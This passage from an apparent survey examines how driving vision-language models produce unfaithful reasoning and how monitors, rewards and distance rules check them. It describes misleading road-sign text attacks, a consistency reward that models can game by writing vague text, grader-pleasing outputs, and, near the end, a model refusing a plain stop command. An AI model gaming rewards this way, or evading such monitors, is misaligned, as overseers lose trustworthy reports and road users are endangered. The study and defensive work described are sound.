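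The study's defence separates reading the scene from making the decision, and checks whether each piece of text is trustworthy before the model acts on it. It kept over 95% of the helpful signals and cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%. Much of the testing involved image editing and household robots, so these percentages may not hold for a car in traffic.

An assessor should measure both how often a driving controller follows false signs and how often it obeys real ones. A controller that ignored all writing would score perfectly on the first measure but would drive past a real "road closed" sign.

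## Training and design changes that aim to reduce the errors

A model that learns from false reasons will probably write false reasons, so the first remedy concerns the examples developers train it on.

### Reasons written with the outcome in view

As with AutoVLA, the model that writes these examples often sees what the human driver did next. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs*, compared reasons written with and without that knowledge. People judged the results:

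| | Recorded path shown | Recorded path hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons with a severe hallucination | 50.0% | 29.0% |
| Preferred in a direct comparison | 24.0% | 60.5% |

In one example, a model that had seen the driver turn invented a mandatory-turn sign to explain it. A driving model trained on such explanations could learn to report nonexistent signs whenever it is about to turn. The harm was greatest in scenes where the cause of the driver's action was hard to identify, which are also where developers most want the reasoning to help.

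Hiding the driver's path from the writer still left severe hallucinations in 29% of the examples. It also means the writer may recommend stopping where the driver carried on. Huang and colleagues suggest revealing the path afterwards to check the decision. But a developer who discards every example that fails the check will probably lose many of the difficult scenes.

NVIDIA's labels for Alpamayo, called chains of causation, partly address this problem. As *Alpamayo-R1* describes the process, annotators pick clips that contain a clear driving decision and mark the moment at which the driver made it. They list only causes that were visible up to that moment, so they can't attribute braking to a pedestrian who appears two seconds later. They then choose at most one of seven decisions about speed and at most one of eight about sideways movement, and combine the causes and decisions into a sentence.

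The decision is still whatever the driver did next, so an annotator who knows the driver turned can search the earlier images for a reason. The labels also leave out everything that didn't affect the decision, so NVIDIA's training may explain some of the pedestrians missing from Alpamayo's text.

Labels can also describe the wrong manoeuvre. *Commit2Drive* examined the training labels of MindDrive, a driving model from the group that built ORION, and found that the stated speed decision matched what the driver did over the next three seconds in only 40.0% of frames. It replaced these labels with decisions that a fixed rule calculates from the recorded path. This is consistent with the advice to hide the path, because a rule that outputs "slow down" doesn't invent evidence. A developer could use such a rule for the manoeuvre and have a model that hasn't seen the path write the reasons.

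The team also used a 32-billion-parameter VLM to review a sample of 600 frames. The VLM flagged a contradiction between the stated decision and the car's motion in 62.5% of the old labels and 26.7% of the new ones. Since the new labels match the motion by construction, many of the flags on them are probably mistakes. The VLM also rejected nearly half of the alternative actions that the team's rules classed as safe and legal. It was more useful for finding patterns, and the problems it flagged led the team to add two missing traffic rules.

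### What a model loses in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on driving can damage abilities the general model already had. *CausalDriveBench* compared four driving models with the general models they came from, using its questions about which objects affect the car:

| General model | Score | Driving model | Score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.0% | OpenREAD | 63.8% | −2.3 |
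| InternVL | 62.9% | RecogDrive | 54.3% | −8.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.0% | UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% | −11.2 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 70.6% | Alpamayo 1.5 | 36.9% | −33.7 |

The researchers think the rewards used in reinforcement learning explain the spread in the models' results. OpenREAD rewarded correct answers to driving questions, regardless of the trajectory the model planned. RecogDrive used rewards to train only the planner and kept the language model frozen. NVIDIA trained the whole of Alpamayo and rewarded reasoning that matched the trajectory. The researchers suspect that this tied Alpamayo's reasoning to common manoeuvres and made it worse at answering questions about unusual events.

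This is a hypothesis from three models that differ in many other ways. OpenREAD practised answering questions, so its small loss may only show that practice preserves a skill. UniDrive-VLA can't support the explanation, because the paper doesn't list a reward for it. RecogDrive's language model lost ground even though no reward ever changed it, so imitation alone may have a cost. (Some of that gap may come from the comparison, which used InternVL 3.5 although RecogDrive's developers started from InternVL 3.)

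Alpamayo's decline also can't be due only to lost causal knowledge. It scored 16.7% on two-option questions about whether an object was irrelevant, where guessing would average 50%, so it must have strongly favored the wrong answer or given many answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

The researchers found a further sign of damage in the model's internal numbers. They measured each layer's effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which its numbers vary from one input to another:

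effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of the variation that lies in direction i. Variation spread evenly over four directions gives a rank of 4, and variation in a single direction gives 1. On three of the four kinds of question, the average over the last ten layers was between 43 and 58 for Cosmos-Reason2 but between 1.4 and 3.7 for Alpamayo 1.5. Its last layers therefore barely distinguished one question from another. That fits the low scores but doesn't identify the training stage responsible.

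A developer can find which training stage changed the error rate by asking the model the same questions after each stage and counting unreadable answers separately. To test the researchers' explanation, the developer could train two copies of the model from the same starting point, one with the consistency reward and one without.

### Why imitation alone doesn't tie the path to the text

A planner trained only on recorded drives has no reason to use the decision it receives. *Commit2Drive* includes a short proof. Let x be a scene, c(x) the decision recorded for it and a(x) the recorded path. Training a planner P by imitation minimises the average of

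ℓ(P(x, c(x)), a(x)),

where ℓ measures the difference between two paths. Now take a second planner, P′, that ignores the decision it receives and works out the usual one from the scene:

P′(x, c) = P(x, c(x)).

If every recording of a red light pairs the decision "stop" with a stopping path, the planner can learn to stop at red lights without using the decision. A planner that ignores the decision would then produce the same paths on all the training data as one that uses it, so both would have the same training error. More recordings of the same kind won't change this. The planner needs examples in which the scene stays the same while the decision and the path both change.

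Renz, Chen and colleagues trained their 2025 model SimLingo on simulated alternative futures for a scene, each paired with an instruction. When the Commit2Drive team tested the released model, its path matched instructions to stop, slow down or speed up in 94% to 100% of frames.

The team then replaced SimLingo's commentary, its stated reasoning, with a different decision. The path followed the new decision in only 32% of frames on average, ranging from 13% for "slow" to 67% for "accelerate". Training had paired the alternative futures with outside instructions rather than the model's commentary, so it made the path depend strongly on instructions but only weakly on commentary.

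The commentary had some influence on the plan. Changing it from "slow" to "accelerate" raised the planned final speed by 3.1 m/s on average. Removing it changed the planned manoeuvre in 13.9% of frames, compared with 7.3% when rerunning the model unchanged.

### Making the decision a commitment

Commit2Drive applies the same idea to the model's own decision. Its language model has only 0.5 billion parameters. It chooses whether the car should stop, slow down, keep its speed or accelerate, and adds a target such as "stop within 16 m". A lookup table and a small network convert the decision and target into a code for the planner, which also receives information about the scene. The decision controls only speed, because the navigation command already determines the route.

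The researchers created the training examples by changing the timing of each recorded path to fit the other decisions. They removed versions in which the car would hit another road user or break a traffic rule. This left an average of 2.7 permitted decisions per scene, each with its own path.

These are the results for speed decisions. The first two columns come from the same ten simulated routes, and the last comes from separate tests in which the researchers overwrote the decision:

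| Model | Planned path matches the stated decision | Car's actual motion matches it | Planned path follows an overwritten decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindDrive | 19.9% | 19.8% | 27–30% |
| SimLingo | 40.4% | 80.6% | 13–67% |
| Commit2Drive | 98.2% | 47.6% | At least 99% |

Commit2Drive therefore raises both agreement and dependence, at least within a single plan. The alternative paths account for most of the gain. Without them, the planned path followed every overwritten decision in only 32.4% of frames, and mismatches with the stated decision rose from 2.0% to 25.0%, as expected from the proof.

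But the car's motion matched the stated decision less than half the time, because the model makes a new plan at every step. It may output "stop within 16 m" and plan a stop, then output "keep speed" half a second later and plan that instead. Each plan matches its text, but the car never stops. SimLingo's statements predicted the car's later motion much better, even though they often contradicted its own plan.

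A planner that follows the language model's written decisions will also follow the wrong ones. When MindDrive's decision and path conflicted on recorded drives, the decision was wrong in 71% of cases and the path in 13%. Commit2Drive's open-loop collision rate was 0.50% when the researchers supplied the correct decision and 1.31% when an earlier version of its language model supplied one. The version trained without alternative paths, which often ignored the decision, had a slightly lower rate of 1.16% with the same language model. This doesn't show that following the decision makes driving worse overall, because the 1.16% figure comes from a single training run and the version trained with alternative paths drove better in closed-loop simulation.

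The overwriting tests also show how far the planner will go. On the full set of recorded test frames, the researchers imposed 32,810 decisions. The paper's counts imply that 4,680 of these would have led to a collision or broken a traffic rule. The planner failed to follow at most 1% of all the decisions, or 328, so it must have planned at least

(4,680 − 328) / 4,680 ≈ 93%

of the unsafe or illegal ones. On the road, the only scene-based safeguard is that the model can't choose to keep its speed or accelerate when its detectors report a red light for its lane. The collision check used in training relied on the recorded future, which a moving car doesn't have. If the detectors miss a pedestrian, "accelerate" is still available.

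The effect on driving is modest. Commit2Drive scored 78.5 for driving, compared with 73.2 for MindDrive on the same computer, but MindDrive's developers had reported 78.0 for their system. All the Commit2Drive results come from its own developers, who promised to release the code after publishing the paper.

In Counterfactual VLA, by Peng, Ding and colleagues, the model proposes a manoeuvre, considers its consequences and can revise it before producing a trajectory. This could correct a bad decision, but it helps only if the trajectory depends on the revised manoeuvre. An assessor can test that by overwriting the manoeuvre after the revision, as the Commit2Drive team did with its own model.

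### Rewarding text that matches the path

NVIDIA instead used reinforcement learning to make Alpamayo's text and trajectory more consistent. The model produces several outputs for the same scene, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. According to *CausalDriveBench*, the reward scores the quality of the reasoning, its consistency with the trajectory, and the trajectory itself (distance from the human driver's path, collisions and smoothness). NVIDIA added the consistency reward because it had found that rewarding only the quality of the reasoning made the trajectories worse.

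*Alpamayo-R1* reports that this stage improved consistency by 37% and reasoning quality by 45%. If consistency is a share of outputs, it can't have been above 73% beforehand, because 73% × 1.37 is 100%. The reasoning score is harder to trust because a large reasoning model provided the feedback during training and a model of the same kind measured the improvement. Training this way can teach a model to produce outputs that score well with such graders, even if its reasoning hasn't improved.

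Outside tests of Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 only partly support the reward. Version 1.5, which was trained with the reward, depended more on its text than version 1 did, but its other improvements could explain that. Neither *VLADriveBench* nor Manalu and colleagues found a clear improvement in agreement, which the reward measures.

### A consistency reward that favours vague text

Suppose a developer gives a reward of 1 if the trajectory is one the text allows and 0 if it isn't. With a pedestrian crossing ahead, the model produces four outputs:

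| Text | Trajectory | Reward | Difference from the average (0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop for the pedestrian" | Stops | 1 | +0.25 |
| "Stop for the pedestrian" | Holds its speed | 0 | −0.75 |
| "Adjust speed to the conditions" | Stops | 1 | +0.25 |
| "Adjust speed to the conditions" | Holds its speed | 1 | +0.25 |

The precise text averages 0.25 below the group mean and the vague text 0.25 above it, so training will make the model write vaguely more often. The last output receives a full reward despite driving at the pedestrian, because its text is consistent with any action.

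A reward for the trajectory would penalise that output, but it wouldn't favour precise text, since it ignores the wording. A reward for the quality of the reasoning could. If the trajectory matches a precise statement with probability q, switching to vague text gains 1 − q in consistency. Precise text earns more overall only if

w × (quality of precise text − quality of vague text) > 1 − q,

where w is the weight of the quality reward relative to the consistency reward. With equal weights and q = 0.7, the judge must score vague text more than 0.3 lower. At q = 0.95, a difference of just over 0.05 is enough. The temptation is therefore greatest early in training, when the model's text and trajectory often disagree.

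This kind of reward might have led Alpamayo 1.5 to use its frequent "keep distance" sentence, which fits almost any speed, but the model could equally have learned it from its training labels. NVIDIA could check by comparing the model's text before and after reinforcement learning.

A model can also score well by rarely changing its statement. Suppose the text is "keep speed" in 90% of frames and "slow" in the rest, and the trajectory keeps its speed in 90% of frames and slows in the rest. Even if the two have nothing to do with each other, they will agree in

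0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of frames. The Commit2Drive team corrects for this by dividing the measured disagreement by the disagreement expected from chance, which is 18% in this example. A result of 0 means perfect agreement, and 1 means no better than chance.

ORION's stated decision about whether to yield disagreed with its planned path in only 23.8% of frames, but the corrected figure was 0.97. Commit2Drive's figure was 0.03 for planned speed but 0.82 for the car's actual motion.

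A developer can remove the advantage of vague text by requiring each output to name one manoeuvre from a fixed list and giving no consistency reward to outputs that don't. The list of fifteen decisions NVIDIA uses for labelling would be a reasonable start. The text could still contain an invented reason for the right manoeuvre.

### Keeping invented objects out of the text

One way to prevent invented reasons is to limit what the language model can claim about the scene. Before Commit2Drive's language model decides what to do, ordinary software gives it short statements based on the car's detector output, such as "car 12 m ahead, in lane, stationary".

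The researchers chose this design after comparing ORION's answers with its own detectors. In 12.9% of frames, the two disagreed about whether there was a hazard ahead. The language model was wrong in 84% of the disagreements that the simulator could resolve. For red lights, the detectors and the language model were about equally accurate, so the design should help more with hazards than with lights.

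A language model that relies on object detectors can make mistakes because the detectors did. The object list covers only cars, vans, trucks, bicycles, pedestrians, traffic cones and traffic signs, and includes at most six objects within 40 metres. It would leave out a mattress on the motorway, even though a language model might recognise one.

Huang and colleagues let their model describe the scene freely but reward it for accuracy. The model first receives the camera images, the car's recent motion and a navigation instruction, and writes its reasoning and decision. It then sees a set of possible paths and chooses one. If it saw the paths from the start, it could compare them with each other instead of working out what the situation required.

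The reward is

R = M × (Σ wₖbₖ / Σ wₖ),

where M is 1 if the model chose the path closest to the human driver's and 0 otherwise. Another VLM writes a list of criteria for each scene in advance, without seeing the recorded path. For each criterion k, wₖ is its weight and bₖ is 1 if the reasoning meets it. Suppose the criteria are to mention the red light (weight 3), mention the pedestrian (weight 2) and decide to stop (weight 3). Reasoning that leaves out the pedestrian earns 6/8, or 0.75, if the chosen path is right, and nothing if it is wrong.

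These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on 500 difficult scenes. A larger language model gave the reasoning score, which has a maximum of 1:

| Training | Chose the right path | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 0.431 |
| Reward for the right path only | 76.4% | 0.442 |
| Reward for the path and the reasoning | 77.9% | 0.658 |

Rewarding only the right choice of path raised accuracy by 20 points but left the reasoning almost as poor as before. A developer who tracked only accuracy would think the model had learned to understand the scene. Adding a reward for reasoning greatly improved the reasoning text but had little effect on the choices. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, started with better reasoning, which improved less, from 0.738 to 0.822.

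However, the reward can miss hallucinations, because its criteria only add points and the judge that applies them reads the text without seeing the images. Reasoning that meets every criterion but also mentions a nonexistent cyclist can still earn the full reward, unless one of the criteria rules it out. In the test, the model picks a path from a list, so the results don't show how it would drive. The reasoning score also doesn't show whether the text caused the choice.

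Training the eight-billion-parameter model to copy the answers of a much larger one, Qwen3.5-397B, gave even better results, with 84.1% of paths right and a reasoning score of 0.934. But Qwen3.5-397B also produced the reasoning scores, so it was scoring imitations of its own answers, though Huang and colleagues report that its scores agreed strongly with people's. The copying lowered the smaller model's average on general visual tests from 54.8% to 51.8%, while training with the full reward raised it to 56.1%.

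## Checking the model while it drives

Even a well-trained model will sometimes plan something dangerous, so a car needs checks that run while it drives. These checks must be fast. In NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator, Alpamayo 1.5 makes a new plan every tenth of a second, and a car at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) covers 1.5 metres between plans. If a check takes four seconds, the car travels 60 metres before it gets the result.

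### From a sentence to a claim about the waypoints

*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) presents monitors that raise an alarm when Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory doesn't carry out the manoeuvre in its text. The best one measures sideways movement from the middle of the lane, which avoids the errors that simpler agreement rules make on bends.

In one example, the model's text was "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane", but its trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the line along which the car was first pointing. The monitor checks this in four steps:

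1. It gets a detailed local map and lists the routes the car could follow from its current position.
2. For each route, it adds up the squared distances between the waypoints and the lane centre, and keeps the route with the smallest total.
3. It works out each waypoint's position relative to that route. Here the lane bends right, and the car moves from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it.
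4. It gives the text and these numbers to another model, the judge, which scores the match from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.

The car moves 1.5 metres to the left within its lane, so the trajectory matches the text. The monitor raised a false alarm when it used the same judge without the lane positions.

The second step could hide some errors. If the text is "keep lane" but the trajectory takes a motorway exit, the exit may be the best-fitting route, and the lane positions would then match those of a car staying in its lane. The judge also receives the raw waypoints and the change in heading, which may be enough to reveal the mistake.

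### Detection, false alarms and delay

The test data are 150 pairs of text and trajectory from simulated drives through scenes reconstructed from real recordings. Annotators first judged whether each text was reliable, meaning true to the scene, safe to follow and logical, and found that only 100 were. Of the other 50, 43 contained a claim about the scene that was false or that the images didn't support. Of the 75 texts about keeping to the lane, 61 were reliable, compared with only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes.

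The researchers tested the monitors on the 100 reliable texts. In 26 of these pairs, the trajectory didn't do what the text described.

| Monitor | Judge | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of phrases and fixed thresholds | None | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Raw waypoints | Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | Not measured |
| Lane positions added | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | Not measured |
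| Lane positions added | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Lane positions added | Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| Lane positions added | Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

None of these is both accurate and known to be fast enough. Qwen's verdict arrives long after the 6.4-second trajectory has ended. Jev keeps up because it outputs only a probability for each score, not text, but it raised false alarms on 30% of the matching pairs. The delays also exclude the time needed to prepare the lane positions.

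Some of the remaining errors came from reading the text too literally. For example, Qwen rejected a "stop" because the car was creeping forward at a few centimetres per second. The monitor also has no data about other road users, so its judge has to use the car's own speed to assess "keep distance". This is a serious limitation for Alpamayo 1.5, whose most common sentence is about keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead.

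### When the text and the trajectory are both wrong

The main gap in agreement monitoring is that it misses errors when the text and the trajectory agree but are both wrong.

Yu and colleagues also had people judge whether each trajectory was safe. Nine of the 100 trajectories with reliable text were unsafe. Seven of these didn't match their text, and the lane-aware monitor flagged all seven, whichever judge it used. The other two were sensible manoeuvres carried out dangerously.

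The test of the monitors excluded eight of the 17 unsafe trajectories in the data because their texts were unreliable. On the road, the monitors would receive unreliable texts too, and the researchers leave automatic screening to future work.

They also collected 15 unsafe trajectories with reliable text from especially hazardous scenes. Five of the 15 matched their text. The lane-aware monitor raised an alarm for 7 to 10 of the 15, depending on the judge.

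Still, a mismatch is a useful warning. In the main test, 27% of the mismatched trajectories were unsafe, compared with 3% of the matching ones. A simple monitor that raised an alarm whenever another road user was within about two seconds' travel caught four of the nine unsafe trajectories and raised false alarms on 33 of the 91 safe ones. The lane-aware monitor with Opus caught seven and raised 18. (It has more false alarms here than in the table because many mismatches are harmless.)

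### Rejecting a plan instead of raising an alarm

A monitor can also choose better actions. Yu and colleagues describe a tabletop-robot system by Wu and colleagues that samples several action sequences, simulates their outcomes and picks one that fits the robot's written plan. Simulation is much too slow for this in a car, at least with the tools driving researchers use. One simulated drive in AlpaSim takes about 111 seconds.

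*AlpaSafe* (Wang, Guo and Shi, 2026) avoids that delay by training a small network on the results of 12,600 simulated drives. Alpamayo 1.5 samples eight trajectories, and the network predicts each one's score, collision risk and risk of leaving the road. AlpaSafe removes a trajectory if another has a lower value for one risk and no higher value for the other, then chooses the highest-scoring trajectory that remains. This takes 0.75 milliseconds and does not use the stated reasoning.

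The car had an at-fault collision or left the road in 6.41% of drives when it always followed the first sample, and in 4.93% with the selection rule. The researchers chose that rule after analysing results from the same scenes, so the improvement might be smaller in new ones. The network can't reject all eight trajectories. It gets its information about the scene from Alpamayo's internal numbers, so it probably can't compensate if a pedestrian is missing from them.

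*Causal Scene Narration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the trajectory with the navigation instruction instead of the model's text. Before a left turn, the last waypoint had to be more than 20° to the left, or 3.6 metres to the side at 10 metres ahead. The monitor detected no violations on 16 simulated routes, each driven five times. But the software around it also limited steering and throttle throughout the drive, which cut short evasive manoeuvres. In one set-up, adding this software lowered the average driving score from 40.5 to 35.7, although the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly.

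### Spread between sampled trajectories

Large differences between trajectories sampled for the same scene may be a sign that the model can't handle it. Mayumu and colleagues measure the spread as

U = (1/T) Σₜ √(Varₖ[xₖ(t)] + Varₖ[yₖ(t)]),

where xₖ(t) and yₖ(t) give the position of trajectory k at waypoint t, Var is the variance across the trajectories, and T is the number of waypoints. Suppose four trajectories follow a straight road and their last waypoints are 10, 10, 30 and 30 metres ahead. The average is 20 metres and each is 10 metres from it, so the spread at that waypoint is 10 metres.

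The number alone doesn't reveal whether the car is in danger:

| Last waypoints | Spread there | Possible situation |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20 and 20 m | 0 m | All four trajectories run into an undetected pedestrian |
| 10, 10, 30 and 30 m | 10 m | Waiting behind a parked van and passing it are both safe |
| 10, 10, 30 and 30 m | 10 m | Two of the trajectories run into a pedestrian |

When Mayumu and colleagues blurred and partly covered Alpamayo 1's images, the spread averaged 0.978 metres and exceeded their 0.35-metre threshold in 208 of 265 runs. They don't report the spread for clean images, so it isn't clear whether an alarm at 0.35 metres would distinguish damaged images from normal ones.

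Robotics researchers have tried other measures. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes methods that draw ten actions at each step, group the similar ones and calculate how evenly the actions are divided between groups. Other methods it describes look for an abrupt change in the sampled actions between steps. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) makes small changes to the model's parameters and checks whether the actions still agree. This method doesn't require labelled failures, which are costly to collect and may not cover conditions nobody has encountered yet.

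A monitor also has to avoid hiding a short warning by averaging uncertainty over the whole run. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) points out that a failing robot may look confident for most of a run, with brief spikes of uncertainty just before it fails. If a failing run of 100 steps has an uncertainty of 0.1 for 97 steps and 0.9 for three, its average is 0.124, which is lower than that of a harmless run that stays at 0.15. Taking the highest value over a short window correctly ranks the failing run as more uncertain.

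### Changes in the reasoning, and declining to answer

A sudden change in the stated reasoning could also be a warning. If the text changes from "stop for the pedestrian" to "the road is clear" in a tenth of a second and nobody has moved, at least one of the statements is wrong. But comparing exact words would raise constant alarms, because Alpamayo 1's text often varies with the random seed alone. The monitor should compare the named manoeuvre and its cause, and allow for real changes such as a light turning green. It would still miss cases where the trajectory changes but the text doesn't, which are common with degraded images.

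Models can also respond to uncertainty by declining, and they can learn to do this when their images are insufficient. In *GroundControl* (2026), a study of navigation agents, abstaining from tasks with high uncertainty lowers the failure rate, but a car already on the road can't abstain from driving.

It also doesn't need to react to everything it is unsure about. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) estimates how much a plan would improve if the car knew more:

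gain = (J_cautious − J_resolved) / J_cautious,

where J is the cost that the planner assigns to a plan. J_cautious is the cost when the planner allows for everything the car is unsure about, and J_resolved is the cost in one plausible version of the scene. The system averages the gain over many such versions. Suppose the cautious plan costs 10. If knowing a cyclist's exact position would lower that to 6, the gain is 40%, and the system might ask a larger model in the cloud for help. If knowing more about a person on the far pavement would lower it only to 9.9, the gain is 1% and the system carries on. But the calculation can only include uncertainties that the car's perception software has registered.

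### A second model as the monitor

Independent checks do not use the driving model's text. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) draw the planned trajectory on the front-camera image and ask a separate VLM whether it is safe. Without further work, Qwen3-VL-8B flagged only 4.6% of the trajectories that would cause a collision within 2.5 seconds in the CARLA simulator.

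The researchers then used a method called conformal prediction to set the alarm threshold from examples with known outcomes. In its simplest form, the developer takes n dangerous trajectories and ranks them by how strongly the monitor's score contradicts the label "unsafe". To miss at most 10% of dangerous trajectories, the developer sets the threshold at rank

k = ⌈(n + 1) × 0.9⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 examples, k is 90, so the monitor flags any new trajectory that scores no worse than the 90th example. Marques and colleagues replaced the VLM's own answer with a score computed from its internal state, and adjusted the threshold to give more weight to similar scenes.

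The monitor then flagged 89.6% of the colliding trajectories, but also 51.8% of the safe ones. Only about a quarter of its alarms were correct, even though about one in six test frames was dangerous. The promised miss rate applies only to scenes like the examples used to set the threshold.

A second model may also share the first one's weaknesses. The researchers tested the same method with Cosmos-Reason2, the backbone of Alpamayo 1.5. If both models inherited the same weakness, using one to monitor the other would not reveal it.

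### A distance rule

A car can also enforce simple physical limits, whatever the language model writes. The best-known limits come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017. Mayumu and colleagues suggest using RSS as a safety floor when a monitor's confidence is low.

Its rule for following another car assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as possible. The car behind keeps accelerating during its reaction time and then brakes more gently. The minimum gap is

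d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind, v_f the speed of the car in front, ρ the reaction time and a the acceleration during it. The car behind brakes at b_min or harder, and the car in front at no more than b_max.

Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², minimum braking of 4 m/s² and maximum braking of 8 m/s²:

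| Part of the calculation | Working | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Travel during the reaction time | 15 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 7.75 m |
| Braking distance of the car behind, from 16 m/s | 16² / (2 × 4) | 32.00 m |
| Braking distance of the car in front (subtracted) | 15² / (2 × 8) | 14.06 m |
| Minimum gap | 7.75 + 32.00 − 14.06 | 25.7 m |

If the gap falls below 25.7 metres, the car must brake, even if its text gives a reason to accelerate.

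The rule protects the car only if its sensors have detected the car in front. For a stationary car, v_f is zero and the minimum gap rises to 39.75 metres. If the detector finds that car 60 metres ahead, there is plenty of room. If it finds it only 20 metres ahead, the approaching car uses up 7.5 metres in its reaction time and has 12.5 left. Braking at 8 m/s², it still hits the stationary car at

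√(15² − 2 × 8 × 12.5) = 5 m/s.

If the detector never finds the stationary car, there is no gap to check, and the rule allows any speed.

The distance rule therefore needs a perception system that doesn't rely on the language model, ideally with different sensors. If two systems each miss 5% of obstacles and their misses are unrelated, both will miss 0.25% of obstacles. If they fail on the same obstacles, perhaps because both use cameras and it is dark, both will miss 5%.

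Checks on distance and speed also can't catch every mistake. Li and colleagues point out that checks such as RSS aren't designed to detect a misread direction or a hallucinated object. For example, a car could keep a safe distance from traffic while turning into a closed road.

Adding a physical check can make driving worse. Li and colleagues tested one based on time to collision, usually defined as the seconds left before two road users would collide if neither changed speed. With the check, the average driving score fell from 32.5 to 22.0. The car completed less of its routes and scored worse on collisions and traffic violations.

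### How often a monitor can afford to be wrong

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but a monitor that checks ten plans a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If every plan is safe, it raises

36,000 × 0.01 = 360

false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. To raise only one an hour, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.003%.

Most alarms would be wrong even if the monitor were good at detecting danger. Suppose the car has one dangerous moment an hour, lasting two seconds, and the monitor flags 90% of the 20 plans made during it and 1% of all other plans. That gives 18 correct alarms and about 360 false ones, so fewer than 5% of the alarms are correct. At the 51.8% false-alarm rate from the CARLA test, there would be more than 18,000 false alarms an hour, though ordinary roads may produce fewer than the hazardous scenes in that test.

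Requiring two alarms in a row reduces false alarms. If they were independent, a 1% rate would fall to 0.01%, or about 3.6 an hour. But consecutive images are nearly identical, so a mistake in one will often recur in the next.

Yu and colleagues tried this with Qwen as the judge, on 92 pairs of which 25 were mismatched. The counts below follow from their published rates:

| Alarm raised after | Mismatches caught (of 25) | False alarms (of 67) |
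|---|---|---|
| One flag | 22 | 16 |
| Two flags in a row | 15 | 2 |
| Three flags in a row | 11 | 2 |

The second flag removed 14 of the 16 false alarms but also seven real detections. The third removed another four real detections but no more false alarms, which suggests that the remaining two came from persistent errors.

### What the car does after an alarm

The right threshold depends on how the car will respond to an alarm. With the strictest threshold, 77% to 88% of the lane-aware monitor's alarms were correct, but it caught only 27% to 42% of the mismatches. Yu and colleagues think this would suit a drastic response, such as an emergency manoeuvre. A loose threshold caught at least 88% of the mismatches, but over half of its alarms were false, so they recommend it only for minor responses, such as saving the plan for review. They tested recorded plans, so they don't know whether acting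 on the alarms would make driving safer.

Slowing down is the car's mildest response. Reducing speed from 15 to 10 m/s cuts the RSS gap to a stationary obstacle from 39.75 to about 20.4 metres. But slowing down doesn't correct a trajectory that steers into the kerb, and a car that slows on a motorway for no visible reason endangers the traffic behind it.

Stopping puts the driver behind at more risk. Under the assumptions in the worked example, that driver needs a gap of 25.7 metres if the car brakes at 8 m/s² but only 11.6 metres if it brakes at 4 m/s², so a gap of 20 metres is enough only for the gentler braking. If it is uncertain whether there is a hazard, the car should therefore brake gently when it has room. The car could also block an ambulance or stop on a railway crossing, but moving out of the way afterwards can be dangerous too. In 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco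 hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over.

Handing control to another planner keeps the car moving. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (Janssen, Braat and colleagues, 2026) pairs a neural network that contains no language model with a planner that follows explicit traffic rules. The software adds up the risk from nearby objects, lane markings and right-of-way rules at each point on the network's path. If the highest total exceeds 0.7, the rule-based planner takes over.

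They tested 160 simulated scenarios in which another vehicle ran a red light:

| System | Collisions with vehicles | Collisions with trees or fences |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 48 | 0 |
| Original network with the rule-based planner | 5 | 7 |
| Newer network on its own | 8 | 0 |

The handover prevented most crashes with other vehicles, but in seven scenarios the second planner commanded a sharper turn than the car could make, and the car left the road. With these included, the combined system had 12 collisions, four more than a newer network with no backup. The combined system also ran slower than real time and received some exact information from the simulator, including the speeds of other vehicles. A real car would have to estimate this information, possibly with the same sensors that caused the alarm.

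A person can recognise situations that neither planner can handle, but needs time to understand them. If a passenger takes five seconds to look up and take the wheel, a car at 15 m/s covers 75 metres first, so it still needs a safe automatic response until then. The passenger may also stop responding if most alarms are false. A remote operator also depends on the car's cameras, and in fog or darkness those images may have caused the alarm.

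## Judging whether the controller is safe enough for public roads

Engineers use a safety case to argue in writing that a car's remaining risk is acceptable for public roads. A hallucination rate or an agreement score isn't enough by itself, so they have to connect these scores to the ways the car could hurt people. For each hazard, they make a claim, break it into smaller claims and attach evidence to each.

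In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) wrote such an argument for Talk2Drive, an open-source system that obeys spoken commands. Speech software transcribes the driver's words, and a language model picks one of several prepared driving scripts. The hazard was delayed steering, and they considered two causes, a model that answers too slowly and one that doesn't do what the driver wants. They gave four general-purpose models 30 commands each.

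The longest delay between speech and command was about five seconds for three of the models and 105 seconds for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. At 15 metres per second, a car covers almost 1.6 kilometres in 105 seconds. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused the command "Stop here please". In another run, the transcript of "Slow down and move to the right lane" was empty, but Claude Opus 4.5 still ordered a lane change to the left.

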